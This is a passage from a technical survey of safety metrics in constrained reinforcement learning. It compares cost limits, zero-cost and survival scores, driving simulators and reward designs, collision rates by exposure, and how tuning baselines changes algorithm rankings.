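Theory predicts at least the direction of this result. If we toss a coin before each episode to choose between the best policy for d = 15 and the best policy for d = 35, the average cost is at most 25 and the average return is halfway between the two policies' returns. The best policy for d = 25 must achieve at least that return, so lowering the limit from 25 to 15 loses at least as much return as raising it from 25 to 35 gains.

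A paper that uses a cost limit of 15 will therefore tend to report lower returns than one that uses 25, even if the algorithms are equally good. The experiment covered only PPO-Lagrangian, so it doesn't show whether the ranking of algorithms changes with the limit.

### Papers that ask for episodes with no cost at all

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) rejects any positive cost limit. It argues that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, and requires the probability of ever entering an unsafe state to be zero. Because costs are never negative, this is equivalent to requiring an expected cost of zero. The hard constraint and the expected-cost constraint are therefore the same when the limit d is 0, but differ when d is positive.

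Their algorithm, SB-TRPO, works out the largest cost reduction that one small policy update could achieve. It then requires only a fixed fraction of that reduction, 75% in the main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to raise return. They report two scores over N episodes, where R_i and C_i are the return and cost of episode i:

safety probability = (number of episodes with C_i = 0) / N

safe reward = (sum of R_i over episodes with C_i = 0) / N

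A policy that earns 10 in every episode but incurs some cost in half of them has a safe reward of 5. Its ordinary return is 10, so the two measures can't be compared directly.

Safety probability and average cost can't go in the same column either. With binary costs and 1,000 steps, an unsafe episode has a total cost between 1 and 1,000. An average cost of 25 is compatible with any safety probability from 0 to 97.5%, and a safety probability of 68% is compatible with average costs from 0.32 to 320. The results of Wagner and colleagues on Point Goal at level 2 show that this matters in practice. The last column divides the average cost by the share of unsafe episodes.

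| Algorithm | Average cost | Safety probability | Average cost of an unsafe episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 18 | 68% | 56 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 17 | 79% | 81 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 17 | 81% | 89 |

All three would pass at d = 25 with almost the same cost. SB-TRPO had unsafe episodes more often, but they were milder. On Car Push, SB-TRPO had half of P3O's average cost (14 against 28) but a slightly lower safety probability (71% against 76%), although the second difference is within the variation between seeds.

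Wagner and colleagues ran the older algorithms with a cost limit of 0, which puts Lagrangian methods at a disadvantage. The multiplier λ falls only when cost is below the limit, and cost can't be negative, so λ can never fall. When they reran four of the older algorithms with a limit of 15, the results depended heavily on the task. On Swimmer Velocity, CPO's safety probability dropped from 99% to 0.1%, with no gain in safe reward. On Car Circle, it dropped from 99% to 54%, but safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3. Wagner and colleagues concluded that the looser limit made the older algorithms less safe on the easier tasks without substantially improving reward. This conclusion fits the Swimmer Velocity results much better than CPO's results on Car Circle.

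A limit of zero can also stop an agent from learning. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent an extra input, a learned estimate of how many steps separate it from an unsafe state. Mani and colleagues tried a limit of 0 on a task where a robot hand turns a pen and on tasks where a robot runs without falling, but the policies learned nothing, so they used 0.1 instead. In these tasks a failure costs 1 and can happen only once per episode, so the expected cost equals the probability of failure, and a limit of 0.1 allows failure in at most 10% of episodes. Their other tasks had limits of 1 (driving) and 10 (Safety Gym), and there the expected cost does not give the probability of failure.

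Safety can also be scored as the probability of survival. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, treat each unsafe step as a chance that the episode ends there. If G is the total cost up to a random stopping time, the survival score is the average of e^(−λG), where λ is here a fixed number that sets how strongly cost reduces survival. They prove that this score can stay the same while the expected cost grows without bound. For example, with λ = 0.1, a policy whose total cost is always 7 scores about 0.50. A policy whose total cost is 0 half the time and 1,000 the other half scores about the same, although its average cost is 500.

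The two measures agree if G follows an exponential distribution. In that case, the expected cost is at most d exactly when the survival score is at least 1/(1 + λd), which is 0.29 for d = 25 and λ = 0.1. Milosevic and colleagues checked this condition on Safety Gymnasium, where two running robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, came closest to meeting it. The condition failed on CarButton, where one of their two algorithms, tested with several fixed values of λ, either exceeded the cost limit of 25 or lost nearly all its reward.

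Finally, a paper can train with one definition of safety and report another. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) trained driving policies with an expected-cost limit of 25, but scored them by the shares of episodes with costs above 25 and above 100. In its hardest traffic setting, the PPO-Lagrangian policies had 39.2% of episodes above 25 and 31.6% above 100. Since 31.6% of episodes each cost more than 100, the average cost must be above 31.6, which exceeds the limit of 25 used in training.

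| Source | Limit during training | Safety scores reported |
|---|---|---|
| Tomilin and colleagues | 25 | average cost of the final policy |
| Wagner and colleagues | 0 for the older algorithms | share of episodes with no cost; average cost |
| Mani and colleagues | 0.1, 1 or 10 | failures or cost during training |
| Tetteh and Fleming | 25 | share of episodes above 25 and above 100 |

Converting between these scores requires the cost of each individual episode. A paper that publishes only an average has already discarded that information.

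### Fixed penalties

CRAX also includes PPOCost, which is PPO with a fixed penalty weight of 1. Because this weight isn't adjusted to meet a set amount of cost, as it would be under a constraint, the final cost can vary widely between tasks. At level 1, it was 1.0 on Humanoid Velocity, 10.2 on Point Goal and 150.8 on Point Push.

On Point Goal, PPOCost was too cautious. Its cost was less than half the limit, and its return was 27.1, against 34.3 for PPO-Lagrangian. On Point Push, its cost was 150.8, far over the limit. A larger weight on cost might not have helped, because a much better policy existed at the weight of 1 and PPOCost failed to find it. Leaving discounting aside, PPOCost's objective is return minus cost, which gives its own policy 26.9 − 150.8 = −123.9. PPO-Lagrangian's policy, with a return of 26.6 and a cost of 17.6, would score 9.0 on the same objective.

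Across all tasks and levels, PPOCost, which uses a fixed penalty, met the limit in 50% of cases and PPO-Lagrangian in 96%. But on Walker Pathway at level 3, PPOCost had the highest return of any algorithm that met the limit, about twice that of PPO-Lagrangian.

The cost limit d does not affect how PPOCost trains, so changing it changes only whether the trained policy counts as safe. PPOCost's policy on Point Goal has a cost of 10.2, so it counts as safe at d = 25 and unsafe at d = 10.

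### When an extra cost term only moves the limit

Some methods add a second signal to the cost, such as a danger score that an image model assigns to each camera frame. In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) prove that there is a case where the resulting policy has fewer collisions even though the signal did not help the agent recognise danger. In that case, adding the signal has the same effect as changing the cost limit.

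Let c be the true cost, u the added signal and b > 0 its weight, so that the agent trains on c + bu. Write E[c] and E[u] for their averages under a given policy. The result assumes that these averages lie on a straight line, which mathematicians call an affine relation:

E[u] = αE[c] + β

The numbers α and β must be the same for every possible policy, and 1 + bα must be positive. The proof takes four steps.

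1. The average of the new cost is E[c] + bE[u].
2. Replace E[u] with αE[c] + β. The average becomes (1 + bα)E[c] + bβ.
3. The constraint requires this to be at most d. Subtract bβ from both sides and divide by 1 + bα, which is positive and so doesn't reverse the inequality:

   E[c] ≤ (d − bβ) / (1 + bα)

4. This is the original constraint with a different limit. It permits exactly the same policies as the modified problem, and the reward hasn't changed, so the best policy is also the same.

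If d = 25, b = 10, α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, the effective limit is (25 − 5)/(1 + 0.5) = 13.3. A policy with a true cost of 13.3 has an average signal of 0.05 × 13.3 + 0.5 = 1.17, and 13.3 + 10 × 1.17 = 25, which equals d.

A paper might report that the baseline has a cost of 25 and the new method a cost of 13.3, both trained with a cost limit of 25 ("d = 25"). The new method looks almost twice as safe, but the baseline would have the same best policy as the new method if its limit were 13.3. The obvious control is to rerun the baseline at that limit.

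The signal can also loosen the limit. Researchers sometimes subtract a reference level from a score, which can make its average negative. With α = 0.02 and β = −1, the effective limit rises to (25 + 10)/1.2 = 29.2.

The straight-line condition is hard to meet. Suppose two driving policies both have a true cost of 20, but one follows other cars closely and has an average danger score of 1, while the other keeps its distance and scores 0.2. No single line fits both, so here the signal adds information that the true cost lacks. Tetteh and Fleming did not test whether any real signal meets the condition. Their result also covers only which policies the constraint permits, and two equivalent problems can still differ in how easily an algorithm learns to solve them.

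The proposition is most relevant to methods that average a signal over many episodes before using it. In their earlier driving paper, Tetteh and Fleming added a weighted danger score to the excess cost that drives the multiplier λ. The score was averaged over a whole round of training and measured relative to a reference level. Averaging removes the information about which moments were dangerous, so the score can only raise or lower λ in that update.

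### Violations during training

CRAX's cumulative-violation score is the average excess over d during training, divided by d. If C(t) is the policy's episode cost after t training steps, and training runs from T₀ to T₁, then:

cumulative violation = 1 / (d(T₁ − T₀)) · ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

For example, a policy that has a cost of 125 for the first fifth of training and stays under 25 afterwards scores (100 × 0.2)/25 = 0.8.

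Tomilin and colleagues calculated the score at level 1 for PPO-Lagrangian, PID-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS. On Humanoid Velocity, all four finished within the limit, with costs between 3.1 and 19.3, but all except FOCOPS exceeded it during training, P3O by an average of more than 25. FOCOPS stayed within the limit mainly because it barely learned to move. Its return was 228, compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian.

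P3O had the worst cumulative violation on every task where any method exceeded the limit, except Point Circle. Yet it had the most wins in CRAX's final results, eight across the three levels. P3O is therefore one of the strongest options for training in simulation, but it looks like the riskiest of the four methods for training on a physical robot.

The two Lagrangian methods show a smaller version of the same effect. They finished with similar results on many tasks, but wherever either exceeded the cost limit during training, PID-Lagrangian exceeded it by less, as Stooke and colleagues designed it to do.

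Mani and colleagues instead measured training safety by counting every failure. The robot hand dropped the pen about 6,700 times during training with CPO and about 4,800 times with their extra safety input. This count includes failures that the cost limit would permit and, because it is a total, is comparable only between runs of the same length.

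## Driving simulators, their rewards and their collision rates

Driving papers usually report collisions instead of accumulated cost, and a collision seems easier to interpret than a cost of 25. The share of episodes that end in a collision still depends heavily on how the other cars behave, how much reward the car gets for speed, and how far it drives in an episode.

### highway-env step by step

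highway-env is a free simulator that Edouard Leurent released in 2018. It shows cars as rectangles on a road seen from above. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, rewrote its main task to run faster and set out the rules in full. The agent's car drives on a four-lane highway with fifty other vehicles ahead of it. Each step works like this:

1. The agent receives a table of five rows and five columns. The rows are its own car and the four nearest vehicles ahead. The columns record whether a vehicle is present, its position along and across the road, and its speed in both directions.
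2. The agent picks one of five actions: left, right, faster, slower or idle. These change a target lane or a target speed, which can be 20, 25 or 30 metres per second.
3. Two simple controllers turn the targets into smooth steering and acceleration, with 15 small corrections per step.
4. The other vehicles move according to fixed rules.
5. The agent receives its reward. If its car has hit another vehicle, the episode ends.

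The lowest target speed is 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, so the agent can't choose to stop. When it comes up behind slow traffic, it can only slow down to 20 m/s or change lanes.

The other vehicles adjust their speed with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula from traffic research:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ the speed its driver wants, s the gap to the vehicle in front and s* the gap the driver wants. The gap the driver wants grows with speed and with Δv, the rate at which the vehicle is closing in. The other symbols are a minimum gap s₀, a time gap T, a maximum acceleration a and a comfortable braking rate b. With s₀ = 10 m, T = 1.5 s, a = 3 m/s² and b = 5 m/s², a driver at 25 m/s wants a gap of 47.5 m behind a vehicle at the same speed, and about 64 m when closing in at 5 m/s.

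A second rule, MOBIL, handles lane changes. A vehicle changes lanes only if the driver behind it in the new lane would not have to brake too hard and its own gain in acceleration is large enough compared with the acceleration other vehicles lose. Rachum and colleagues randomise the IDM settings from vehicle to vehicle, but every driver on this road still keeps a distance and checks before changing lanes. A low collision rate in highway-env is therefore evidence that a policy can drive among considerate drivers.

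### What a crash costs

The reward at each step is

r = −1 · [collision] + 0.4 · speed + 0.1 · lane

The bracket is 1 on a step with a collision and 0 otherwise. The speed term rises from 0 at 20 m/s to 1 at 30 m/s, and the lane term rises from 0 in the leftmost lane to 1 in the rightmost. In the rightmost lane, a car earns 0.5 per step at 30 m/s, 0.3 at 25 m/s and 0.1 at 20 m/s.

The collision penalty is very small. It equals the reward for two steps of the best possible driving, or the speed bonus for two and a half steps, and each step lasts one second. Most of the deterrent comes from the fact that a crash ends the episode. If a car at full speed crashes on step 20 of 40, it loses 1 point for the collision and the 10 points (20 × 0.5) it could still have earned. If it crashes on the last step, it loses only the 1 point.

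If the episode instead continued after a crash, a car at 30 m/s that hit something every six seconds would still outscore a perfectly safe car at 25 m/s. Discounting has a similar effect because it reduces the value of the future rewards lost in a crash. With a discount factor of 0.8, all future driving at full speed is worth at most 0.5 × 0.8/0.2 = 2 points, so a crash can lower the return by at most 3 points.

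Rachum and colleagues use a normalised version of the reward for benchmarking, (r + 1)/1.5, which always lies between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to every reward gives the car a bonus for each step it survives, and a crash ends those bonuses, so the normalisation is a harmless change of units only if every episode has the same length. The table compares a safe car at 25 m/s with faster cars that have a constant risk of crashing. It assumes 40 steps in the right-hand lane without discounting.

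| Speed | Crash risk per step | Episodes with a crash | Return, original reward | Return, normalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 0 | 0% | 12.0 | 34.7 |
| 30 m/s | 0.5% | 18% | 18.0 | 36.2 |
| 30 m/s | 1% | 33% | 16.2 | 32.9 |
| 30 m/s | 2.5% | 64% | 12.1 | 25.0 |

Under the original reward, a car that crashes in 64% of episodes scores slightly higher than one that never crashes. Under the normalised reward, a car that never crashes scores higher than one that crashes in only 33% of episodes. Two papers could use different versions under the same name, "the highway-env reward", and their agents could learn to accept very different levels of risk.

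A training run by Rachum and colleagues shows how a speed bonus can favor less safe driving. In the first million steps, their PPO agent learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps the rate had reached 0.85. The agent then learned to speed up, and it crashed more often while its return continued to improve. A comparison by return would have favored the later, less safe policy. A researcher who stopped training at four million steps would also have reported a safer agent than one who had the computing budget to continue.

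### Five papers that use the same simulator

The reward above is a default, and researchers often replace it. In *Generating and Evolving Reward Functions for Highway Driving with Large Language Models* (2024), Han, Yang and colleagues had a language model write the reward. They gave the model a description of the task and the simulator's code with the reward removed. The model wrote several candidate rewards, and the researchers trained a new agent on each for 20,000 steps. The model then received the best candidate and its results, such as the collision rate, and wrote improved versions. After five rounds, the new reward beat the official one by an average of 22% in success rate. A success was 40 decision steps without a collision, and each of the three traffic settings had 100 test scenarios.

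The comparison is fair in using the same learning algorithm for both rewards, with settings that suited the official one, but less fair in allowing the language model several attempts with feedback and the official reward only one. The phrase "22% higher" is also ambiguous. If the success rate started at 50%, it could have risen to 61% or to 72%, so collisions could have fallen from 50% to 39% or to 28%.

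The new policies may also have been slower. An example reward that Han and colleagues print is no higher at 30 m/s than at 25 m/s, whereas the official reward is 0.2 higher per step. The revised version of that example also gives 60% of its weight to not having crashed. The paper's two scores, success rate and number of safe steps, don't measure speed, so slower driving could explain part of the gain.

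Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, deliberately used several flawed rewards to test whether human corrections could make up for them. One reward gives 2 points for high speed and subtracts 1 for a crash, so a crash at high speed still gets a positive reward on that step. Two others only subtract 1 for a crash. Jiang and colleagues left one of these unchanged and rescaled the other to run from −1 to 1, which raised the reward for an ordinary step from 0 to +1. The rescaled version therefore rewards every step without a crash, as the normalised highway-env reward does.

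Another test of the method used 500 corrections from real people. The resulting policy drove at 29.0 m/s on average and crashed in 22% of episodes. A policy that only imitated the corrections drove at 27.9 m/s and crashed in 41%. The safer policy was also faster, so slower driving can't explain its lower crash rate.

Two further papers use highway-env without reporting a collision rate. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied whether people could understand a shield, a lookup table that blocks any action whose risk is too high. Their shield enforced a distance of 20 metres and allowed no risk in its model of the road. With two lanes and a fixed speed it had 358 entries, and with three lanes and a variable speed it had 232,216, which they summarised in decision trees averaging a few dozen nodes. Their agent earned a bonus for driving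 in the leftmost lane, the opposite of highway-env's default.

Kusari (2020), in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, chose starting positions to expose the agent to more varied traffic. In highway-env this raised the variety of situations and the return. The run by Rachum and colleagues showed that a higher return can come with more crashes, so we can't tell from the return whether Kusari's agent became safer.

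| Paper | Reward | Traffic | Safety or other score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rachum and colleagues | −1 crash, 0.4 speed, 0.1 right lane | 4 lanes, 50 vehicles | survival, return | stages of one PPO run |
| Han and colleagues | written by a language model | 3 or 4 lanes, three densities | 40 steps without a crash | official reward |
| Jiang and colleagues | five versions | straight road, several lanes | share of episodes with a crash, distance, speed, lane changes | reward only, corrections only, other combinations |
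| Rieder and colleagues | bonus for left lane | 2 or 3 lanes | size of the explanation | the full shield |
| Kusari | speed minus collisions, adjustable weights | randomly placed vehicles | variety of states, return | ordinary starting positions |

Only the crash figures might be comparable across these papers. Jiang and colleagues report the share of episodes with a crash, and the success rate as Han and colleagues define it is 100% minus that share. Comparing the two would require the same number of lanes, the same density and the same episode length. Length alone makes a large difference. One of the collisions that Rachum and colleagues analysed happened 235 steps into an episode, so a 40-step episode would have ended before it. If the risk of a crash were the same at every step and 85% of cars were undamaged after 240 steps, 97% would be undamaged after 40.

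Returns cannot be compared across papers, because each paper sums different quantities. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable. For example, the 22% and 41% in the user study come from the same task and the same set of human corrections.

### MetaDrive, CARLA and nuPlan

Three other simulators appear often in this field, and they differ from highway-env in almost every respect.

MetaDrive, which Li, Peng and colleagues introduced in *MetaDrive* (2021), joins road pieces such as curves, ramps and roundabouts into new maps, each with its own scenario number. It can also load recorded traffic, and it uses a physics engine. The agent usually receives distance readings like those of a laser scanner. MetaDrive reports a cost alongside the reward, normally 1 for hitting a vehicle or an object or for leaving the road. In its safety version, an episode continues after the car hits another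 vehicle, so one episode can contain several collisions, and the number of collisions per episode is not the same measure as the share of episodes with a collision.

CARLA is the most detailed of the four. It renders towns in three dimensions with weather and daylight, models wheel friction and suspension, and offers cameras, laser scanners, radar and GPS. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed around 100 papers that used CARLA. More than 80% used model-free methods, which learn from trial and error without modelling how the world responds. The review's list of key papers has 20 entries for DQN, a method that estimates the value of each action, 16 for PPO, 13 for SAC and 12 for DDPG, another method for continuous control. The list has no category for constrained methods such as CPO, although one of the hybrid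 methods uses a Lagrangian constraint. Much of the driving literature therefore handles safety through the reward rather than a separate cost limit.

Papers that use the same simulator can differ in what the agent sees, how they score it, and which towns and traffic they choose. Delavari and colleagues describe agents that receive a single grey camera image, a coloured overhead map of the surroundings, or exact distances. The most common scores are success rate, collision rate, deviation from the lane, and the driving score, which combines progress with penalties.

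nuPlan starts from recordings of people driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues presented it in *nuPlan* (2021). The planner being tested receives the positions of nearby road users and a map, not camera images, and takes over the recorded car for about 15 seconds. The other vehicles then behave in one of two ways. In the non-reactive mode they repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does. In the reactive mode they follow IDM.

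Replayed traffic is realistic until the planner does something that the human driver didn't do. If it brakes earlier, the recorded car behind may hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down. nuPlan therefore penalises only collisions that it classifies as the planner's fault. Reactive traffic avoids this problem, but its simulated drivers are considerate, like those in highway-env.

| | highway-env | MetaDrive | CARLA | nuPlan |
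|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | simple equations of motion | physics engine | detailed vehicle dynamics | simple equations of motion |
| Usual input | list of nearby vehicles | distance readings | camera images, laser scans or exact positions | nearby road users and a map |
| Other traffic | reactive | reactive or replayed | reactive | reactive or replayed |
| Source of scenarios | random placement on a highway | generated or recorded | modelled towns and scripted events | recorded city driving |
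| Typical score | crashes per episode, return | success rate, cost | success rate, collision rate, driving score | composite score from 0 to 100 |

### A highway paper that runs in CARLA

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same five actions as highway-env and also uses 40-second episodes, but it runs in CARLA, with exact vehicle positions instead of camera images. The car's top speed is 10 m/s, half the lowest target speed in highway-env, and the surrounding traffic starts at 5 or 6 m/s.

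Their reward function gives points for speed only while the car keeps a safe distance. In the merging and exiting tasks, a collision subtracts 320 points. An episode has 320 steps, each worth at most 1 point, so the penalty equals the best possible return. In highway-env, the collision penalty is a twentieth of the best possible return over 40 steps.

The method works as a filter. A safety table checks the distances to four neighbouring vehicles and marks which actions are safe. If the main network proposes an unsafe action, a network trained without that action makes the next proposal, and so on through up to three layers. If the car is too close to all four neighbours, the table permits keeping the current speed, because at least one action must be available.

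Yan and colleagues tested the method and several baselines on a two-lane road, first in ordinary traffic and then with other vehicles that sometimes forced their way into the car's lane. These are the shares of episodes without a collision:

| Method | Ordinary traffic | Forced lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| The new method | 100% | 92.9% |
| Safety check with the paper's state and action mappings | 100% | 87.5% |
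| Safety check alone | 100% | 38.0% |
| Lagrangian DQN | 96.9% | 37.9% |
| Rule-based expert that takes over in danger | 89.1% | 78.1% |
| Plain DQN | 8.6% | 5.0% |

In ordinary traffic, three methods tie at 100% and the rule-based expert scores lower than the Lagrangian method. With forced lane changes, the expert scores more than 40 percentage points higher than both the Lagrangian method and the simple safety check. Changing the rules for the other drivers can therefore reverse a ranking even when the simulator, the road and the actions stay the same.

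Collision rates should also be reported alongside task completion. When the task was to leave the highway, the rule-based expert avoided a collision in 97.8% of episodes but took the exit in only 0.1%. The new method avoided a collision in every episode and took the exit in 80.2%. Even for the same baseline, collision rates varied widely by task. The plain DQN avoided a collision in 9% of episodes on the two-lane road and 97.3% of merging episodes.

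Yan and colleagues conclude that their algorithm maintains collision-free behaviour in training and deployment. This holds for their ordinary traffic, but the collision rate was 13.4% on the three-lane road with forced lane changes.

### How driving rewards go wrong

Most driving rewards are the sum of several terms. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sorted these terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and found no standard definition for any of the four.

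The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for a collision, which is the same for a scrape in a car park and a crash at full speed. In some papers the penalty grows with speed v, for example as −x(v² + 0.5), where x sets the scale. With x = 1, the penalty for a crash is 4.5 at 2 m/s and 400.5 at 20 m/s. Neither version distinguishes a near miss from careful driving. To separate them, a designer can penalise a short time to collision, which is the time until two vehicles would meet if both kept their present speed.

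Progress terms can also reward the wrong behavior. A car rewarded for speed or distance gets that reward even when it drives away from its destination. A reward for matching the speed limit doesn't account for fog or heavy traffic. Comfort terms can work against safety too, since a penalty for hard braking applies even when the car brakes to avoid a child. Abouelazm and colleagues found that many papers left comfort out.

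The greatest difficulty is combining the reward terms. Most of the papers in the review add them, and others choose weights by hand. In a sum, a large enough reward for progress can outweigh the penalty for a collision. One alternative is to rank the terms strictly, so that the agent considers comfort only when choosing among actions that are already acceptably safe. This removes the weights, but the designer still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

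Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined such rewards closely in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023). One of their examples, which Abouelazm and colleagues retell, is a car behind an obstacle that blocks the road. A person would wait. But suppose the reward function subtracts 0.5 points per second of waiting and 20 points for a crash, neither of which looks absurd by itself. A car that expects to wait longer than 40 seconds then scores higher by crashing.

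Knox and colleagues proposed eight sanity checks for finding such problems before training. One is to work out how often a car could crash before the reward stopped favouring it over a safe alternative. According to the earlier table, under highway-env's original reward, a car at 30 m/s can crash about once every 1.2 km and still score as well as a car that drives at 25 m/s and never crashes. Under the normalised reward, the break-even point is about one crash every 4 km. No human driver would accept either rate. Abouelazm and colleagues welcomed the checks but noted that they are hard to carry out by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

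### CaRL and a simpler reward

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner et al., 2025) replaces the long sum of reward terms with one main term, the share of the route the car completes. Serious infractions end the episode. Milder ones multiply the progress reward by a number below 1, so the car earns less for the distance it covers while breaking a rule.

This largely removes the problem of the blocked road. Suppose a car has completed 40% of its route when it meets the obstacle. If it crashes, it keeps 40 points and loses the chance of the other 60, whereas if it waits, it keeps the 40 and can still earn the rest when the road clears. Extra progress can't make up for a crash either, because the car makes no further progress after crashing.

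The simple reward also made training easier to scale. PPO updates its policy from batches of experience, and larger batches are easier to spread over many processors. Jaeger and colleagues found that when they enlarged the batches, PPO failed to optimise a popular, more complicated reward but improved with the simple one. They could therefore train on 300 million samples in CARLA and 500 million in nuPlan, using one machine with eight graphics processors.

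In CARLA, the policy reached a driving score of 64 on the long-route benchmark longest6 v2, far higher than earlier reinforcement learning methods with more complex rewards. In nuPlan, it scored 91.3 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with reactive traffic on the Val14 benchmark, the best result for a learned planner, though rule-based planners are also competitive there. Doing well in two such different simulators is good evidence that the design isn't specific to one of them, but weaker evidence about the reward alone, because the amount of training was also part of the method.

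None of these three scores is a collision rate. In nuPlan, a planner that causes a collision with another road user normally scores zero for that scenario. An average of 91.3 could come from a planner that is perfect in 91.3% of scenarios and causes a crash in the rest, or from one that never crashes but loses a few points in every scenario for uncomfortable driving and slow progress.

### Collisions per episode, kilometre or hour

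Even a plain collision rate is hard to interpret without knowing the exposure, or amount of driving, it covers. Suppose two papers each report a 2% collision rate. In the first, 2% of 40-second episodes have a collision. The car drives at 25 m/s, so each episode covers 1 km and the car has one collision per 50 km. In the second, 2% of 10 km routes have a collision, which is one per 500 km.

The next table applies the same 2% to four kinds of episode. The second row uses the average speed of 7.34 m/s that Yan and colleagues measured in ordinary three-lane traffic.

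| Episode | Distance | One collision per |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds at 10 m/s | 150 m | 7.5 km |
| 40 seconds at 7.34 m/s | 294 m | 14.7 km |
| 40 seconds at 25 m/s | 1 km | 50 km |
| 10 km route | 10 km | 500 km |

The size of the safety gap also depends on whether collisions are counted per kilometre or per hour. At 25 m/s, a car with one collision per 50 km has one every 33 minutes. If the car on the 10-kilometre routes drives through a city at an average of 5 m/s, it has one every 28 hours. It is then 10 times safer than the first car per kilometre and 50 times safer per hour.

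Counting collisions per episode instead of per kilometer can reverse a ranking within a single benchmark. Suppose policy A drives at 30 m/s and crashes in 3% of 40-second episodes, while policy B drives at 20 m/s and crashes in 2.5%. B has the lower collision rate per episode, but A covers 1.2 km per episode and B only 0.8 km, so A has 2.5 collisions per 100 km and B has 3.1. A is the better choice for a passenger who needs to reach a particular place. When episodes have a fixed time limit, the per-episode rate favors slow driving, and any method that makes a car more hesitant will tend to lower it.

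Ending episodes at a crash also distorts the distance per collision, because the car doesn't cover the full distance. This hardly matters at a collision rate of 2%. But if 60% of one-kilometre episodes end in a crash, dividing 1 km by 0.6 gives one collision per 1.7 km, while the true figure, assuming constant risk along the road, is one per 1.1 km. Using the kilometres the car actually drove corrects this.

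Composite scores also depend on exposure. Under the original rules of CARLA's public leaderboard, the driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by 0.6 for every collision with a vehicle and by other factors for other infractions. Suppose a car always finishes its route, collides with a vehicle at random once every 2 km on average, and commits no other infractions. Its driving is equally dangerous on short and long routes, but its average score is about 82 on 1-kilometre routes and about 14 on 10-kilometre routes, where it averages five collisions per route.

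## How the tuning of baselines changes the ranking

Two papers can use the same simulator, cost function and cost limit and still reach different conclusions about which algorithm is best, because one of them used a weaker version of the older algorithm. That version may have unsuitable settings, too few training steps, or an implementation that learns more slowly than the original. Experiments on the CRAX benchmark show that the settings alone can make a large difference.

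### One setting on Point Push

CRAX's main results average ten seeds after 500 million training steps. On Point Push at level 1, FOCOPS has a return of 64.3 and PPO-Lagrangian has 26.6. Both stay within the cost limit of 25, so FOCOPS looks more than twice as good.

PPO-Lagrangian has a setting that FOCOPS lacks, the clip ε. This is the fraction by which an action's probability can change before PPO's objective stops improving. If an action had a probability of 0.20, raising it improves the objective up to 0.26 when ε is 0.3, but only up to 0.22 when ε is 0.1. The main table uses an ε of 0.3. Tomilin and colleagues took their basic PPO settings from Brax, an earlier simulator, and noted that these defaults suited locomotion without constraints.

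They then changed one setting at a time, with three seeds and 300 million steps per configuration. The table gives the return on Point Push, with the cost in brackets.

| Algorithm | Clip 0.3 | Clip 0.2 | Clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 (24.6) | 74.7 (25.1) | 81.2 (24.9) |
| PID-Lagrangian | 31.4 (25.2) | 75.3 (24.9) | 81.4 (25.1) |
| P3O | 34.0 (25.3) | 66.7 (25.4) | 82.1 (25.9) |

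FOCOPS, which has no clip, had a return of 50.3 and a cost of 24.2 in the same sweep. PPO-Lagrangian went from half of FOCOPS's return to 1.6 times that return, while its own cost rose by only 0.3. PPO-Lagrangian would also take FOCOPS's only level 1 win in the benchmark's summary table. PID-Lagrangian and P3O had slightly higher returns, but their costs were just over the limit.

The tuned PPO-Lagrangian even had a higher return than unconstrained PPO, which has a return of 64.5 in the main table. An algorithm that ignores cost should be able to do at least as well as one that obeys a limit, so a clip of 0.3 was probably a poor choice for unconstrained PPO on this task.

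The other two tasks in the sweep show the same pattern to different degrees:

| Level 1 task | PPO-Lagrangian, clip 0.3 | PPO-Lagrangian, clip 0.1 | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 33.9 | 37.2 | 36.8 |
| Point Push | 25.3 | 81.2 | 50.3 |
| Reacher Reach | 38.0 | 108.7 | 112.9 |

At the default clip, FOCOPS leads on all three tasks. At a clip of 0.1, PPO-Lagrangian is slightly ahead on Point Goal, far ahead on Point Push and slightly behind on Reacher Reach. Tomilin and colleagues described FOCOPS as strongest on navigation tasks and Reacher, but at level 1 much of that advantage seems to come from the default clip hurting its competitors' performance. They did not run the sweep at levels 2 and 3, where FOCOPS's lead on Point Goal is much larger.

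FOCOPS improves with tuning too. One of its settings controls how strongly it resists changing the policy. In a separate sweep with 500 million steps and three seeds, lowering this setting from 1.5 to 0.5 raised its return on Point Push from 52.8 to 71.2, with a safety cost of 24.0. That is still below PPO-Lagrangian's 81.2, which took only 300 million steps, but the gap shrank from 31 points to 10.

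A gap of 10 points is not enough to call PPO-Lagrangian the better algorithm. FOCOPS's default settings gave 52.8 with three seeds and 64.3 with ten, so changing the seeds alone can move the result by more than 10 points. The best value in both sweeps was the lowest one tried, so lower values might work better.

### Identical settings are not neutral

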